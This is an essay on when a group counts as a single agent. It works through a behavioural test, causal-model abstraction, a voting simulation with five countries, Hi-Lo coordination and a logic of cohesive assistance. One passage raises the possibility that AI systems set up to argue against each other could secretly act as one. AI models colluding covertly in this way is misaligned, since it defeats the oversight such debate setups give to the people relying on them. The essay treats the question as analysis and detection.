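A crowd gathers 50% of the time at the station and 80% of the time at the market. Leo has a 90% chance of earning £50 with a crowd and a 10% chance without one. Mia therefore predicts a 50% chance that he earns it at the station and a 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% chance at the market, and Leo goes to the market. When roadworks cut the chance of a crowd there to 20%, she lowers her prediction for the market to 26% and he moves to the station. Together they behave exactly as one busker who wanted money would, although neither of them wants it.

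Kenton and colleagues suggested that an actor-critic could be described as one agent in a coarser diagram, but gave no argument. Jørgensen and colleagues proved it for a program that makes one choice between two actions. The choice of diagram affects what we expect the program to try to influence. When only the critic is treated as an agent, no agent seems to have a reason to affect the crowd, but the single agent in the coarser diagram does, because crowds bring money.

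The proof relies on the critic rating both actions correctly, but the critic's score doesn't guarantee this. Mia is scored only on her rating of the place Leo goes. If she rates the station correctly at 50% and the market at 10%, he will go to the station and never find out that she was wrong about the market. Each is doing the best they can given what the other does, but a busker who wanted money and knew the odds would choose the market.

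### Parts that never change

Jørgensen and colleagues also proved that a group isn't a non-trivial agent if every part of it follows a fixed rule that doesn't respond to changes in any other rule. The result holds as long as the detailed model can reproduce every change that the simple model allows, and the simple model keeps all the information about what directly influences the group's behaviour.

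The last condition is needed because a summary that leaves out relevant details can make a fixed rule look flexible. Suppose two shop assistants always put umbrellas by the door in a storm and never in drizzle, and that 20% of rainy days are stormy one winter and 70% the next. If our summary records only "rain", the shop will seem to have changed its policy from putting umbrellas out on 20% of rainy days to 70%, even though the assistants followed the same rule both winters.

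The theorem could help to show that a group of AI systems isn't secretly acting as one, for instance when two of them are supposed to argue against each other. But it covers few interesting groups, because it doesn't apply if even one part of the group can adapt, and that part needn't be a member with goals. For example, in a prediction market where no trader ever changes her mind, money still moves to those who were right, so the price can adapt.

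### Five countries and a thousand citizens

Jørgensen and colleagues then tried to measure how far different voting rules turn a population into an agent. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who vote on how much their country should pollute. Each citizen gains from some pollution at home and suffers from the world total. The researchers changed the citizens' taste for pollution, as a tax or a campaign might, and asked whether they could predict the results by treating each country as a single agent with the utility

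U = *Aq* − *Bq*² − *DT*²,

where *q* is the country's own pollution, *T* is the world total, and *A*, *B* and *D* describe the country's tastes. Such a country does best to choose

*q* = *A*/2*B* − (*D*/*B*) × *T*.

For example, take two countries with *A* = 12 and *B* = *D* = 1. Each pollutes 2, for a total of 4. If a tax lowers the first country's *A* to 9, that country cuts its pollution to 1, but the second raises its own to 2.5 in response.

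The researchers compared three voting rules. The first, called VCG, picks whatever maximises the sum of the citizens' utilities, and uses payments between citizens to give everyone a reason to report their tastes honestly. The second picks the median vote. The third follows the wishes of one citizen chosen at random, like the random ballot that Ngo favours for values. The researchers trained a neural network on 1,000 examples to predict how changes in the citizens' tastes affect the countries' tastes, and tested it on 500 more. The baseline always predicted that pollution would stay the same.

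| Voting rule | Average error, baseline | Average error, countries as agents | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **VCG** | 1.254 | 0.062 | −95.0% |
| **Median** | 1.248 | 0.142 | −88.6% |
| **Random citizen** | 4.645 | 5.077 | +9.3% |

The errors are totals for all five countries. The first result mostly checks the method. We can prove in advance that a VCG country is an agent, because adding up the citizens' utilities gives a formula of the same form as the country's. The median result makes sense because, as long as the same citizen is in the middle, the country does exactly what she would do if she ran it. If the middle passes to somebody with similar tastes, the country does nearly the same.

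The accuracy of these predictions is weaker evidence than it looks. The network could adjust each country's *A*/*B* freely, using information about every citizen in the world, so the formula can fit any pollution levels. To make the two countries above pollute 1 and 3, we only have to set their *A* to 10 and 14. A low error therefore shows that the network learned how tastes affect pollution, but a network without any agents in it might have learned this just as well. The utility function that gives everything a 5 has a more severe form of the same problem.

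Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, similarly warned that if we may choose separately how to translate changes from the detailed model to the simple one, our choice can hide real differences between the models. A harder test would be to work out each country's tastes from its own citizens alone, then change the tastes of people abroad and see whether the country responds as predicted. To estimate *D*/*B* for the first two rules, the researchers kept the tastes of one country's citizens fixed and changed everyone else's, which is part of this test.

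The third result isn't strong evidence against random ballots either. The baseline's error is also nearly four times as large under random ballots as under the other rules, because nobody can predict whose ballot will be drawn. A fairer comparison would use predicted probabilities for each outcome. Still, although all three rules give citizens a reason to vote honestly if they take other countries' pollution as given, random ballots make a country's next move very hard to predict. Encouraging honest voting may therefore not be enough to make a group behave like one agent, which Ngo's definition seems to require.

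### Two players in Hi-Lo

Whether a group is an agent can also depend on how we define rationality. In an appendix, Jørgensen and colleagues consider two players who share a utility function in what amounts to a game of Hi-Lo. Each player gets 2 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low, and nothing if they choose differently.

A single agent making both choices would pick High twice. Two players who each give the best response to the other may both pick High or both pick Low, since neither gains by switching from Low alone. The pair can reach an outcome that a single agent would never choose, so by this standard they aren't one agent, even though they want exactly the same thing.

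Now suppose each player reasons as a *first mover*, choosing as if the other will see her choice and respond as well as possible. Both then pick High, and the pair is one agent. To reason this way, each player needs correct beliefs about what the other wants. This fits Gold and Sugden's finding that unselfish players can share a goal and still fail to cooperate until they change how they reason.

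When a person and a robot assistant have the same utility function, the older test, from Kenton and colleagues, instead assigns all their decisions to one agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this as a mistake and hope to correct it. Their test would presumably also treat the Hi-Lo players as one agent, even if they were stuck on Low.

### Lifting a piano

One can also look at how the members help each other and ignore how the group responds to changes. *A Simple Logic of Cohesive Group Agency* (Troquard, 2025) describes a group by the network of help between its members. If one person tries to do something and another makes sure that trying will be enough, the second has successfully assisted the first. A group brings something about if a suitable network of such assistance connects all its members.

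When three people lift a piano, for instance, each of them tries to lift it, and each makes sure that it will go up if the other two try. In the *Peanuts* cartoons, Lucy is supposed to hold a football while Charlie Brown kicks it. He tries every time, but she usually pulls the ball away, so his trying isn't enough and the two of them never kick it together. (Once she meant well and held it too tight.)

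Troquard's test gives different answers from the behavioural test. Leo and Mia act as one agent who wants money, but neither is trying to earn any, so in Troquard's sense they don't earn it together. The piano lifters may work together perfectly one afternoon and never do anything together again, which leaves little behaviour to predict. Troquard wants to know who deserves credit or blame for a result, and for that the ties between members seem to matter more than how the group would respond to a tax.

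The logic also excludes groups of one by definition. Troquard expects a single person to act coherently, but not "cohesively" within herself. Ngo would want to extend the logic to Joan's sociable and musical parts, but he would first have to list them as agents, and whether they are agents is the point in dispute.

### Ruth takes the test

Suppose the town council offers to match any money spent on a reading room. The teacher, the accountant and the builder may change their minds, and if the committee then spends the money differently, so will Ruth. The same is true if somebody persuades the accountant that a library's roof matters more than its solvency. The same simple model fits both the committee and Ruth for all changes of this kind, so the committee is an agent if and only if Ruth, as trustee of the money, is one.

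Both can fail together. Suppose the majority's preferences form a cycle, as those of Joan's three parts do. The only utility function that fits them assigns every option the same value, so it predicts nothing. Ruth, who follows her advisers faithfully, is then no longer an agent in any informative sense, at least where the library is concerned. The discursive dilemma creates a similar problem for beliefs.

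The two versions may no longer agree if we change something that only one of them contains. Suppose a builder of car parks offers Ruth £1,000 to forget her resolution. If she refuses, the simple model still fits. If she accepts, we need a model with Ruth in it. So whether the simple model fits depends on which changes we allow. Beckers and Halpern make this explicit by attaching a list of allowed changes to every model. In one of their examples, 99 voters watch campaign advertisements, and the simple model keeps only the totals for three groups of voters. This model works if we change which advertisements run, but it isn't clear what changing a single person's vote would correspond to in it.

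Troquard's logic separates the two versions more easily. The teacher and the builder help each other to get the reading room, while the accountant votes against it, so on a natural reading those two bring it about and the full committee doesn't. Ruth's advisers don't know that they are advising her, so she builds the reading room alone.

### Opening the box

Some philosophers doubt that we can judge a group from outside. Moen, in *Redundant Group Agency*, argues that when a group votes on connected questions, its members often have reason to misstate their beliefs about the questions they care less about. If one of Clara's judges wanted the caterer to avoid liability, he might deny that there was a contract, even though he believes there was one. The group may then form a false belief that we can't predict by treating it as an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues could accept this, since by their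 standard a group that we can't predict as an agent isn't one.

Corver (2025), in *Explaining collective agency*, raises an objection that is harder to accommodate. Corver argues that our main evidence about what a group believes and intends should be what its members believe and intend, so we have to look inside the group to interpret it accurately. A country that decides by the median vote shows why this may be right. From outside, it can look like a single person with steady tastes for years, but if a campaign makes a very different voter the median, what the country seems to want will change. We could predict that change only if we knew about the voters.

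Nesov could welcome the behavioural test, because it allows an individual to be composite in effect, regardless of how she was built. He would have to give up the idea that any program is an agent, at least if the word is to help us predict anything. That may be a small concession, since he was already willing to analyse things that aren't agents by asking which computations influence them.

The test also gives Ngo something he wanted, because it applies at any scale. A country that passes it can take part in a larger game with other countries, just as its citizens take part in the game at home. This goes some way towards the theory that Jan Kulveit asked for, in which wholes and parts are the same type of thing. But the simple model works by leaving out what happens inside the group. A coalition therefore passes most easily when its members' conflicts don't affect what it does, and Ngo wants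 a theory of agency to explain those conflicts. The voting study also takes the voting rules as given, so it can't explain why citizens who keep losing would go on accepting them.
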